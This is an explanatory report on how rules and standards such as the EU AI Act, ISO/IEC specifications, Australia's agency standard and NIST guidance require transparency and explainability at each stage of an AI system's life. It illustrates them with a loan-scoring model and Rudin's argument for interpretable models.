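# Transparency and explainability requirements across the stages of AI development

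## What transparency and explainability mean, and the stages of an AI system's life

Lawmakers, standards bodies and companies expect artificial intelligence (AI) systems to be transparent and explainable, especially when a system helps decide who gets a loan or a job. Transparency means making information about an AI system, including how it was made and how it is used, available to people who need it. Explainability means being able to tell a person, in terms they can understand, why the system produced an output. The two overlap, but an organisation can provide one without the other. They are also required at different times, because a supplier can describe its training data before anyone uses the system, but no one can explain a loan refusal until it has happened.

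For example, a bank that lends to individuals might buy a scoring model from a supplier, which trained it on records of past loans and whether the borrowers repaid. The model scores each applicant using two inputs, income and existing debt. The bank sets a cut-off and refuses applicants who score below it. Real scoring models use many more inputs, but two are enough to show the difficulties.

### Three properties that come apart

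Interpretability, the third common term, is best used only for the model itself. An inherently interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation directly. A short table that adds points for income and deducts them for debt is interpretable in this sense, but a neural network with millions of learned numbers is not, even if anyone may download it. TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability from two international standards organisations (ISO/IEC, 2025), notes that access to a model's contents is of little use unless people can understand them.

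If the supplier uses such a network and publishes everything about it, including the code and the training records, the system is about as transparent as it can be. Yet nobody who reads the files could tell an applicant why the bank turned her down.

Now suppose the supplier keeps all of that secret but adds a second program, which probes the finished network and reports which input counted most in each refusal. Engineers call this report a post-hoc explanation. It gives the applicant an account she can understand, though not necessarily a true one, so the system has some explainability. She still learns nothing about how the supplier built the system, and no one can read the model.

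A system can also be interpretable without being transparent or explainable to the people who use it or are assessed by it. The supplier might seal the short points table inside software, so that the bank sends in two figures and receives only a score. Anyone could follow the calculation in a minute if they could see it, but neither the loan officer nor the applicant can find out the reason for a score. The supplier's staff can, which is why ISO/IEC define explainability relative to "a given human audience".

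People have used "black box" for both the published network and the sealed table. ISO/IEC split the term in two. A closed box shows outsiders only its outputs, while an opaque box lacks inherent interpretability. The sealed table is only closed, and the published network is only opaque. A disclosure rule would therefore open the sealed table at once but do little to make the network interpretable.

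The same specification also distinguishes a rationale from a justification. A rationale gives the causes that affected the system's decision, while a justification gives grounds that would be enough to support the decision, whether or not they played any part in it. Under the ISO/IEC definition, either one counts as an explanation once it is in a form people can understand. So if the model refused an applicant mainly because of her low income, but the bank wrote to her that her debts were too high for a loan of that size, the letter could count as an explanation. A rule-maker who wants the real cause has to ask for it specifically.

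### Explaining a process and explaining an outcome

*Transparency and Explainability*, guidance from the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI, distinguishes two kinds of explanation. A process-based explanation shows that the people responsible followed good practice in designing, building and using the system. An outcome-based explanation gives the reasoning behind one result in everyday language. An applicant who questions a score may want the first kind, to learn why anyone should trust the system, or the second, to learn why it produced that score.

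The supplier could give a process explanation of fairness by describing what it did to find and reduce bias in the loan records, and what its fairness tests showed. The bank could give an outcome explanation by telling the applicant whether someone with the same finances but of another ethnicity would have received the same decision. The Alan Turing Institute lists fairness as one of six kinds of explanation, along with the rationale for a decision, responsibility for it, the data, safety and performance, and the likely impact. Nearly all have a process side and an outcome side, but responsibility is, strictly speaking, all process, because it concerns who answers for what and whom to contact for a human review.

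Process transparency is information on how people designed, built, tested and governed a system, as distinct from why it gave one output. PyKale's *Process transparency*, a teaching page that follows a 2021 framework by Ostmann and Dorobantu for financial services, sorts this information into four levels. For the loan model they would run roughly as follows:

- substantive information, such as what the past loan records contain and what the tests found;
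- procedural information, such as how the supplier assembled the records and ran the tests;
- governance information, such as who approved the model and who is liable if it fails;
- information on which norms and standards the supplier and the bank followed.

The levels apply to work at both the bank and its supplier. When a bank buys its model from a supplier, the governance level also covers the terms between the two firms.

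A loan decision calls for both kinds of account. If a bank rejects an applicant because its records include a loan she has already repaid, "your debt was too high" accurately describes how the model reached its decision, but the decision is still wrong. She can find the error only if she learns which figures the bank used. The boundary between the two kinds of account is unclear even here, since PyKale counts the applicant's input data as process information, while the Alan Turing Institute treats it as part of explaining the outcome.

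There is still a reason to distinguish transparency from explainability. Busuioc et al. (2023), in *Reclaiming transparency*, argue that writers on AI regulation have let explanations of outputs replace transparency in its older sense. The software provider then decides what outsiders see, and nobody outside checks whether the account is valid. For example, a bank that gives every refused applicant a list of reasons may look open even though its software supplier shows no one how it built or tested the model.

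### How official documents use the words

Official bodies have not agreed on one vocabulary. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that NIST, the US standards agency, is now revising, distinguishes transparency, explainability and interpretability. Transparency can show what happened in a system, explainability how it reached a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what the result means to the user. ISO/IEC TS 6254 uses explainability as an umbrella term that covers what others call interpretability but not transparency. The Alan Turing Institute treats interpretability as part of transparency. Recital 27 of the European Union's AI Act, as quoted in *Transparency Obligations*, does the same with explainability, describing transparency as including "appropriate traceability and explainability".

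For the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy economies, transparency starts with telling people that AI is in use. The rationale in its *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* adds that transparency does not generally extend to source code or proprietary datasets. Differences in definition matter in practice because a supplier that promises a bank "interpretability" may mean a model that the bank's analysts can read, or only a note on what the scores mean.

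*Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, a 2024 pilot study by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, systematically compared seven documents. These were the EU AI Act, the 2019 ethics guidelines of the European Commission's expert group, an OECD framework for classifying AI systems, the standards ISO/IEC 22989 (on AI terms) and IEEE 7000 (on ethics in system design), and two German guides, one from the engineering association VDE and one from the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. At least two of the researchers rated each document on 24 criteria, such as whether it links transparency to training data. At least five helped settle each disagreement, and they recorded "unclear" when they could not agree.

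No two of the seven documents have fully compatible conceptions of transparency. The OECD framework and both German guides do not clearly define it. All except IEEE 7000, which covers systems of every kind, link transparency to explaining particular outputs. All seven treat transparency as something to tailor to its audience, but only four name testers or auditors as an audience, and only the AI Act and the VDE guide clearly name regulators.

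Genovesi and colleagues found transparency requirements for both development and operation in every document except the OECD's. This fits poorly with the common complaint that rules demand little before release, but the threshold was low. A document passed if developers had to meet, or at least consider, some transparency requirement during design. The requirement could be clearly implied rather than explicit, so they counted a passage in IEEE 7000 on data specifications. The result does not show how much a developer must disclose early, or to whom. The selection of documents is also small and has a European, partly German, slant, as Genovesi and colleagues acknowledge.

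Standards bodies have since tried to clarify the terms. TS 6254 came out in September 2025, and in November ISO/IEC (2025) published standard 12792, a taxonomy of what an organisation might disclose about a system's context, the system as a whole, its models and its datasets. An organisation may leave out some items, such as those that would expose proprietary code, and may weigh the drawbacks of disclosure against the benefits. The two definitions of transparency still differ by a word. In 12792, transparency means that appropriate information "is made available" to those concerned, while TS 6254 replaces "made available" with "communicated". A supplier that posts a long technical file on its website has made the information available, but has communicated it to the bank only if the file reaches the bank.

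### Four stages and the decisions in each

Lists of the stages in an AI system's life also vary. The 2024 revision of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has seven phases, from planning to retirement, and TS 6254 has eight. An older OECD scheme had four: design (including data collection and model-building), testing, deployment and monitoring. These four are enough for most questions about duties. Retirement raises separate questions, such as what happens to the data, but Genovesi and colleagues found explicit transparency obligations for it in only one of their seven documents, which included no concrete measures for meeting them.

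**Design.** The supplier decides what the model should predict, which past loans it should learn from, which inputs to use, and whether to build a points table or a neural network. The supplier's engineers need a record of these choices. If a bank commissions the model, it needs the record too, because the type of model limits the explanations the bank can give later. No applicant is waiting for a decision yet, but past borrowers already have an interest in what happens to their records.

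During **testing**, someone must choose how to measure success, decide how many errors are tolerable and judge whether the model is fit for release. Developers can already use explanations of single outputs at this stage, by running the model on old loan applications and looking for results it reached for bad reasons. The bank needs the test results and the model's known limits before it buys. Its supervisor, the public authority that oversees it, may want the same evidence in a form it can check. NIST advises testers to pair accuracy figures with test sets that represent the expected conditions of use. A model that performs well on one country's borrowers, for example, may do badly on another's.

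**Deployment.** The bank sets the cut-off, decides whether a loan officer may overrule the score, and chooses what to tell applicants. The officer needs to know how much to rely on the score. The applicant needs to know that the bank used a model, what counted against her, and how to contest the result.

**Monitoring.** The bank and the supplier track how the model performs and decide when to retrain or withdraw it. Conditions change. After interest rates rise, for example, borrowers may struggle with a level of debt they used to manage. Much of the information now has to go from the bank to the supplier, because the bank sees the missed payments and complaints but the supplier is the one able to repair the model. The supervisor needs to know about serious failures, and past applicants may need to know that the bank refused them because of a faulty version.

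The OECD notes that the phases often repeat and don't have to happen in order. Retraining the loan model reopens design choices while the old version is still scoring applicants, so "before release" can refer to more than one point in the model's life.

Questions that one could put to the two firms at each stage include these:

| Stage | To the supplier | To the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Which past loans did you train on, and why did you choose this type of model? | What reasons will you need to give applicants? |
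| Testing | How often does the model err, and for which borrowers? | Did you try it on your own past customers? |
| Deployment | For which uses is the model unsuitable? | Do applicants know that a model scores them, and on which figures? |
| Monitoring | What did you change in the latest version? | Do borrowers repay as the scores predicted? |

### Who needs the information

Duties to inform tend to follow the supply chain. In *AI Governance Roundtable #2* (Chen, 2024), a report on a discussion among officials, companies and academics in Singapore, developers inform deployers and regulators, and deployers inform users and regulators. Deployers need details of the data and model before they adopt a system. Regulators need evidence of compliance, and users need plain notices, information about the system's limits and a way to complain. Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the supplier is the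 "provider", broadly the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market. The bank is the "deployer" because it uses the system under its own authority, though a bank that built its own model would be both.

The term "user" can be misleading here. ISO/IEC give a loan applicant as an example of an end user, but the applicant may never touch the scoring system, which the loan officer uses. "Affected person" is a safer term for the applicant. The applicant and the developer also need different explanations. A developer needs to understand the system's inner workings to repair them. For the applicant, ISO/IEC suggest selecting what she can understand and control, and they accept that such an explanation can favour comprehension over faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed.

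Information also reaches some audiences far better than others. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers. The groups largely agreed on what they wanted, with accuracy and privacy at the top. But only 28% of end-users said that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. And 29% of end-users knew of or had used system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, compared with 73% of builders. The survey covered tools that people choose to use. A loan applicant, who did not choose the scoring model and may not know who supplied it, probably has even less access to information.

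People who agree on these definitions can still disagree about where the main duty should fall. Some would require explainability from the design stage, because the choice of model determines much of what can be explained later. Others would rely on tests, documentation and monitoring, and judge the loan model by how well it performs. Advocates of individual explanation focus on the refused applicant and want the bank to give her reasons she can understand and contest. Others want duties to begin before release, so that outsiders learn about a system while there is still time to change it or hold it back.

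## What current rules require at each stage

The EU AI Act sets duties for every stage of an AI system's life. The bank's loan model comes under its high-risk rules, the strictest for systems it does not ban. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives credit scoring that denies people a loan as an example of a high-risk use. The EU postponed these rules in July 2026, days before they were due to start. For systems like the loan model, they will apply to both the supplier and the bank from 2 December 2027.

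### Design: the data and the type of model

The duties on data are in *Article 10* of the Act, as amended. The supplier must know where its past loan records came from and, since they are personal data, why they were first collected. It must state its assumptions about what the records measure. Treating a single missed payment as the mark of an unreliable borrower, for example, is an assumption others might dispute. The supplier must also look for gaps in the records and for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and act on what it finds. The records must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

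Article 10 lists what the supplier must manage in governing its data sets. The first item, "the relevant design choices", therefore refers to choices about data, not to choices such as whether to use a points table or a neural network. Nothing in Article 10 requires the supplier to consider whether anyone will be able to understand how the model works.

Article 13 requires suppliers to ensure that high-risk systems are "designed and developed" to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This duty applies to the design itself, so a supplier that first considered the bank's needs after finishing its network might already have trouble complying.

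How far the duty limits the choice of model depends on what it means to interpret an output. If the bank only needs to know what a score means, the supplier can use any network and add a note that, say, one in twenty borrowers with a score of 600 failed to repay. If the bank needs to know why a particular applicant scored 600, the supplier has to use a points table or add a post-hoc explanation to the network. The text supports either reading, because it specifies no technique and ties the type and degree of transparency to what the supplier and the bank need to meet their other duties under the Act.

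The appliedAI Institute's guide for developers, *Transparency and Provision of Information*, links explainability techniques to the general duty in Article 13 and to several of its narrower clauses. It presents these techniques as practices that can help a provider comply, and the wording of the law doesn't support a stronger claim.

### Testing against thresholds set in advance

Under *Article 9* the supplier must run a risk management system throughout the model's life. The supplier must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are, add what it learns once the model is in use, and take measures against them. It has to remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and put controls on those it can't eliminate. It must also give deployers the information that Article 13 requires, but warning the bank about a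 risk doesn't excuse the supplier from designing it out where it could have done so.

The supplier must test the model before release, and earlier in development "as appropriate". The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so the supplier has to decide what error rate is acceptable before running them. For instance, it might set a maximum error rate of 10% for every age group.

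These tests must also establish that the system meets the other requirements in the same part of the Act, including Article 13. Read literally, Article 9 obliges the supplier to test whether the bank can interpret the scores, but the Act has no metric for this. One supplier might show sample scores to loan officers and count how many understood them correctly, while another might tick a box to confirm that the manual has a chapter on interpretation. "Prior" is also a loose term, because the supplier must set the thresholds before the test but not necessarily before the design. A supplier could settle on a neural network in January and write its thresholds in June, by which time a demanding standard for interpretation would be expensive to meet.

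### A file that is due at the end of development

The evidence for all this goes into the technical documentation. *Article 11* requires the provider to draw it up "before that system is placed on the market" and to keep it up to date afterwards. *Annex IV* lists the contents, which for the loan model would include:

- the general logic of the system and what it optimises for;
- the key design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them;
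- any trade-offs the supplier made in meeting the high-risk requirements;
- where relevant, the origin of the training data and how the supplier selected, labelled and cleaned it;
- the test metrics and logs, with reports that the responsible people have dated and signed;
- the technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs;
- the plan for monitoring the model after release.

Annex IV's items on design choices and trade-offs cover the choice of model, which Article 10 does not. If the supplier chose a neural network over a readable points table because the network predicted repayment slightly better, the file should record that decision and the reason. But Annex IV doesn't require the supplier to have tried a points table, or to report how much accuracy the network gained.

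The supplier must give the bank a suitably designed system, but it can wait until the last weeks before release to write its account of how it designed that system. By then everyone knows how the model turned out, so the stated rationale is likely to be neater than the real one. Signed and dated test reports are harder to produce afterwards. The supplier must also document its risk management, which is supposed to run throughout development. The Act will therefore produce some early records, but these articles don't require anyone outside the company to look at them while the design can still change. Article 2(8), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes most research and testing before release from the Act.

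Outsiders won't necessarily read the finished file, either. It is intended for national authorities and "notified bodies", the organisations that certify some products before sale. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, biometric systems are currently the only systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses that notified bodies assess. The loan model's supplier would assess its own compliance, and an authority would see the file if it asked. Article 11 gives the bank and the applicant no right to see it. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must provide.

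### What the bank and the loan officer receive

The bank gets instructions for use instead. Article 13 requires them to be "concise, complete, correct and clear". Some of the contents are unconditional, including the model's purpose, the accuracy it reached in tests, and foreseeable circumstances that could make it less accurate or put people's rights at risk. Several others have a qualifier attached:

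| Information for the bank | Qualifier |
|---|---|
| What the system can do to help explain its output | "where applicable" |
| Information that helps the bank interpret the output | "where applicable" |
| Performance for particular groups of people | "when appropriate" |
| Specifications for inputs, or relevant facts about the training data | "when appropriate" |
| How to collect, store and interpret the logs | "where relevant" |

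The supplier must therefore always report the main accuracy figures, but must provide the items most directly related to explanation only under certain conditions. A supplier whose network has no explanation tool could reply that the first row does not apply to its product. The instructions must always describe any technical measures that help the bank interpret outputs, but the supplier may have put very few in place.

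A bank could object that the general duty has no qualifier, so the supplier has broken it if the bank's staff can't interpret the scores, regardless of what the supplier was allowed to leave out of the manual. This reading seems sounder, since the detailed list exists to serve the general duty. But somebody has to raise the objection, and the bank may not do so if it is content with a model that predicts well.

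Information about training data can be lost between the supplier and the bank. The supplier must know where its loan records came from, but it must include this in the technical documentation only "where relevant" and tell the bank something about the training data only "when appropriate". A bank that wants to know whether the records include borrowers like its own customers would be wise to address this in its contract.

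*Article 14* concerns the people who oversee a system, such as the loan officer. The supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, either by building in the necessary measures or by specifying them for the bank to carry out. The officer should be able "to correctly interpret" the output, guard against relying on it automatically, and overrule it. Knowing when to overrule the output depends on interpreting it, because an officer who sees only a score of 540 has little basis for deciding whether it reflects a real risk or a misreading of the applicant's record. But the supplier has to enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". The clause on interpretation also refers to the tools and methods "available", which could mean that less is required of a supplier whose network has few.

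The supplier must also build in automatic logs, which under *Article 12* should help people spot emerging risks and monitor how the system operates. A log could show that the model scored an applicant at 3 pm on Tuesday using an out-of-date income figure, which would help her if she disputed the result. It need not contain the reasons for her score. The Act sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, so the loan model's supplier would decide what to record, as long as the logs serve their purposes.

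The applicant receives none of this information from the supplier. Article 26, on the duties of deployers, will require the bank to tell her that it is using a high-risk system in her case. Any right she has to an explanation comes from Article 86 of the Act and from data-protection law.

### Monitoring after release

Once the bank starts scoring applicants, the supplier must collect and analyse data on the model's performance for as long as the model is in use. Article 72 requires the supplier to use these data to check that the model still meets the requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include Article 13, so the supplier should in principle check whether the bank can still interpret the scores, as well as whether they still predict repayment. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so the supplier has to write it before release.

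According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, part of the Act's preamble, providers should be able to use this experience to improve how they design and develop their systems. For the loan model, most of the evidence would have to come from the bank, but Article 72 refers only to data that deployers "may" provide. Article 26, however, requires the bank to monitor the model's operation and, where relevant, inform the supplier.

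The 2026 amendment replaced the binding template the Commission was due to set for the monitoring plan with guidance that includes a voluntary template. The Commission must publish this guidance by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for the loan model apply. A bank that built its own model could also include the monitoring in the internal systems that financial services law already requires.

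### The postponement, and who escapes the rules

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 delays the AI Act's high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for systems in the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for systems in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The EU attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow national preparations.

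Some systems already on the market are exempt from the high-risk rules. If the supplier releases the loan model before 2 December 2027, the rules will apply to it only if the supplier later makes significant changes to its design. The exemption covers the type of system, not just the individual copy, so the supplier could sell the same model to another bank in 2029 without writing a technical file. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

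Retraining makes this exemption hard to apply. Suppose the supplier retrains its network on newer loans without altering the network's structure or inputs. The amending law doesn't specify whether that is a significant change in design. If it is, the supplier has a reason not to update an outdated model, but if it isn't, a model could keep changing for years and remain exempt.

Despite the delay, Articles 72 and 86 have formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The EU postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and both articles are in Chapter IX. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* points out that the postponement does not cover other obligations relevant to high-risk systems, and Steptoe likewise notes that obligations outside the amendments keep their dates.

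The monitoring duty and the Article 86 right to an explanation probably have no practical effect yet. Both concern high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed chapter. The monitoring duty would also require the supplier to check the model against requirements that are not yet in force. Article 86 requires a system to be both listed in Annex III and high-risk. A refused applicant might still argue that the listing is enough, since credit scoring is on that list today. Even if she succeeded, the exemption for existing systems covers the whole Act except its prohibitions. If the model was already in use, her right would therefore depend on a significant redesign after December 2027.

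### Disclosure duties already in force

Article 50, on telling people about AI, was not part of the postponement. It has applied since 2 August 2026, whatever a system's risk class, as the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) emphasises. Providers must design systems that interact with people, such as chatbots, so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also put machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text. Deployers have duties as well, and the European Commission lists three occasions on which they must inform people:

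- when they use tools that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits;
- when they show people deepfakes;
- when they publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest without human review or editorial control.

Providers must meet their Article 50 obligations before release, according to guidance from the European Commission. The required information must reach people by the time they first interact with the system or are exposed to its content, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, providers of generators that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to start marking output, while newer generators had no grace period. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice on AI-generated content, which the European Commission (2026) accepts as an adequate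 way to demonstrate compliance.

Article 50 does little for the loan applicant. If the bank's website has a chatbot to help people fill in the form, she must be able to tell that it is a machine. But the scoring model does not interact with her, so the article does not require anyone to mention it. The part of the Act that already shapes how companies design their systems requires them to disclose that AI is present, but not to explain a result.

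### The Australian standard

The Australian Government's technical standard for AI in its own agencies has 148 criteria, 90 required and 58 recommended, sorted by stage from design to decommissioning. At the design stage 13 of the 17 criteria are required, and at the training stage 15 of the 20, compared with only 3 of the 11 for deployment. The standard wouldn't bind a private bank, but an agency that used a similar model to decide on hardship loans would have to work through it.

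Three criteria on explainability apply throughout a system's life. The agency must explain the system and its technology, including what it can and can't do (criterion 12). Explaining outputs to end users (13) and explaining how the system uses and shares data (14) are only recommended. An agency could therefore meet the one required criterion by publishing a good general description of its model, without telling refused applicants the reason for their refusal.

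Before release, the agency must test explainability and transparency "as per the requirements" (98). If it never adopted a requirement to explain individual outputs, testers can check only the general description. The agency must then monitor transparency and explainability (136). The monitoring rule doesn't include that phrase, but monitoring will also achieve little if the agency never decided what an adequate explanation would be.

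None of the 20 one-line criteria for training mentions explainability, although it might be expected to matter most when the agency chooses its model. The agency must choose an architecture that suits its data and the system's operation (72), and algorithms that fit the system's purpose (73). Comparing several trained models against acceptance metrics is recommended (88). Explainability could affect any of these choices, but only if the agency had already included it in the purpose or the metrics. During design, the agency must also consider alternatives that don't use AI (28), but no criterion requires it to consider whether a simpler kind of AI would do.

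The EU and Australian rules differ most at the design and testing stages. The EU imposes a general duty to design AI systems so that they can be interpreted but doesn't name a test for this, while Australia names a test and leaves its content to the agency.

| Stage | EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Australian standard (criterion) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole life | Manage risks (Article 9) | Required: explain the system (12). Recommended: explain outputs (13) |
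| Design | Govern the data (Article 10); design for interpretation by deployers (Article 13) and for human oversight (Article 14) | Required: weigh non-AI alternatives (28); plan how to inform users (33) |
| Testing | Test against metrics set in advance (Article 9) | Required: test explainability "as per the requirements" (98) |
| Before release | Complete the technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Required: readiness and assurance checks (118) |
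| Deployment | Supply instructions (Article 13); enable logs (Article 12) and oversight (Article 14) | No separate criterion on explanation |
| Monitoring | Collect data and check continued compliance (Article 72) | Required: monitor transparency and explainability (136) |

### Voluntary guidance in the United States

American federal agencies have addressed similar issues mostly through advice. *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* counts NIST's AI risk framework among the most notable voluntary frameworks that standards bodies were developing in 2022. NIST published it the following year, but can't penalise companies that don't follow it. The framework divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. Explaining the model comes under measurement, along with validating and documenting it. A company that follows the framework would examine the loan model's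 explainability as one property among several, and would decide for itself how much was enough.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance in January 2025 on medical devices that contain AI. It recommends that manufacturers consider transparency from the design stage onward, and sets out what they should tell the agency about the model, its data, its validation and their plans for monitoring it. These recommendations are not binding, but many devices need the FDA's permission before they go on sale, so a manufacturer that ignores the advice still has to satisfy the agency's reviewers. In Europe, by contrast, the supplier of the loan model will have a legal duty to compile its file but will not have to satisfy an outside reviewer before selling the model.

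## The case for requiring explainability from the design stage

Some researchers and engineers think the duty to explain should apply to suppliers while they are still choosing their data and type of model. They argue that these choices largely determine what a bank can truthfully tell an applicant when it refuses a loan. A bank that has bought a neural network can add an explanation tool, but it can't turn the network into something a loan officer can follow. If the supplier trained the network on hundreds of derived statistics, even a perfect report of which ones counted would mean little to the applicant. Replacing the network would mean training, testing and approving a new model, so a duty that first applies at deployment comes too late to change much.

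*Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, calls for interpretability to be "a core design principle rather than a retrospective add-on". It advises data scientists to prefer inherently interpretable models to post-hoc explanations whenever performance requirements allow. The dispute is largely about how often inherently interpretable models perform well enough.

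### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin says she thinks high-stakes decisions nearly always allow the use of an interpretable model. She argues that such a model supplies its own explanation, which therefore matches what the model computed. A post-hoc explanation can only approximate the model it describes. If it matched perfectly, developers could discard the original model and use the explanation instead.

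She also gives practical reasons, mostly drawn from COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and a judge who can't see how it works may not know that. A readable model would make the omission obvious. Similarly, a loan officer using a points table could see that the score doesn't account for a guarantor, because the table has no line for one.

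Data entry errors are another problem, because COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks get each one wrong 1% of the time, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake. Rudin compares COMPAS with a model of three if-then rules that uses only age, sex and past offences. The two were similarly accurate on data from Broward County, Florida.

The COMPAS example supports requiring disclosure at least as much as it supports requiring explainable design. Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. In ISO/IEC's terms, it may be a closed box rather than an opaque one, and its owner could open it without redesigning it.

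Suppliers have little reason to offer simple models, since few customers will pay a fee per prediction for three rules they could copy and apply themselves. Rudin therefore suggests two possible mandates. The stronger would forbid black-box models in certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone introducing a black-box model to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task.

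The weaker mandate would fill a gap in the EU AI Act, which doesn't require the loan model's supplier to try a simpler model. The stronger mandate would be harder to enforce, because a supplier could claim that its network was a tenth of a point better and leave the regulator to decide whether the two models count as equal.

### A loan model that anyone can read

*FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022), which Rudin co-wrote, presents a program that learns points tables from data within minutes. One of its tables predicts whether a borrower will default, using data from the American credit-scoring company FICO. Unlike in the bank example, a higher total means higher risk.

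| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| External risk estimate is 79 or lower | +3 |
| External risk estimate is 70 or lower | +3 more |
| 12 or fewer satisfactory credit accounts | +2 |
| Last credit inquiry 0 months ago, or no data on inquiries | +2 |
| No data on inquiries | −4 |

A second table converts the total into a risk of default:

| Total | −2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
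| Risk | 6.7% | 18.2% | 32.0% | 50.0% | 75.5% | 86.8% |

These risks follow a logistic curve, roughly 1 / (1 + e^(−0.376 × (total − 5))). Each extra point multiplies the odds of default by about 1.46.

An applicant with an external estimate of 75, 20 satisfactory accounts and a last inquiry five months ago gets 3 points and a predicted risk of 32.0%. If the data on her inquiries were missing, she would gain 2 points and lose 4, and her risk would fall to 18.2%. People with missing data may have repaid more often, or the difference may be an accident of how the records were compiled. Anyone who reads the table can spot this oddity and ask about it, whereas a neural network could contain the same quirk without anyone noticing.

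The table also shows that a readable form may not fully explain a decision. Up to six of the ten possible points come from the external risk estimate, which is a summary of other risk markers. An applicant who learns that her estimate was too low still doesn't know what she did wrong. The design-stage view therefore covers the choice of data as well as model.

### What readability costs in accuracy

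The main objection is that simple models predict less accurately. A bank's model that is one percentage point less accurate makes 100 more mistakes in every 10,000 loan applications, including some refusals of people who would have repaid.

Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data arranged in columns with meaningful headings. Her theoretical reason is that a limited dataset usually can't single out one best model. Many models will fit the data about equally well while working quite differently inside. She calls these models the "Rashomon set". If the set is large, it probably includes a model that people can understand.

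Liu and colleagues used one set of bank-marketing data to produce a dozen different five-line tables for predicting which customers would open an account. Each table ranked a random customer who opened an account above a random one who didn't between 76.5% and 77.2% of the time. Such near-ties seem to be common among simple models. They don't show that the best simple model predicts as well as the best complex one, which someone has to check for each problem.

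In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested an interpretable credit-risk model on about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit from FICO's data, with 23 inputs. The model sorts the inputs into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history, calculates a risk score for each group, and takes a weighted sum of the scores. They also constrained the model so that, for instance, a longer credit history could never raise the predicted risk.

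| Model | Accuracy on held-out applications |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' interpretable model | 73.8% |
| XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | 73.2% |
| Best of the neural networks | 73.1% |
| XGBoost on the original inputs | 70.9% |

The top three models differ by less than the variation between test splits, which is about two points, so they are best treated as tied. The last row may matter more. Chen and colleagues had first divided each input into ranges, such as an external estimate below 64, and the other models in the comparison also improved when given the same ranges. This step improved XGBoost by 2.3 points, several times the difference between the models.

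Rudin similarly reports that, in a project on electrical failures in New York City, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant gains.

The interpretable model's designers, including Rudin, produced the credit result using one population in which about half the borrowers defaulted. FICO still recognized the model in a 2018 competition that had asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it.

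A more recent comparison, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. Some methods were reliably better than others at predicting a quantity, but none led consistently at sorting cases into classes, such as repaying or defaulting. For sorting, the usual measures of a dataset's complexity did not help in choosing a method either. A supplier would therefore need to try several readable models, not just one points table, before concluding that they fail on its data and turning to a network. The methods that aim for the shortest models also took significantly longer to train.

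*XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network built to be interpretable. It outperformed simpler interpretable models on nearly every dataset tested, which suggests that a model can be more accurate than those and still be interpretable. It matched black-box models on two datasets and did slightly worse than XGBoost on another.

Some models are also called "interpretable" too easily. Additive models, such as Chen and colleagues', calculate a contribution for each input or group of inputs and sum them. More flexible versions also include contributions from pairs of inputs, which an analyst can plot as a contour map. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that these maps are often too jagged for anyone to check against what they know of the subject. His alternative forces every map into one simple shape. On six benchmarks, it was about as accurate as ordinary additive models and came close to the versions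 with pairs. The relevant comparison for the bank is therefore between a network and a model its analysts can check, and the loss of accuracy may be a little larger than the headline results for "glass-box" models imply.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose performance when the answer depends on many inputs acting together, though they remain competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets. It adds that boosted decision trees generally beat deep neural networks on tabular data. The loan model's supplier might therefore struggle to justify its neural network even on accuracy alone.

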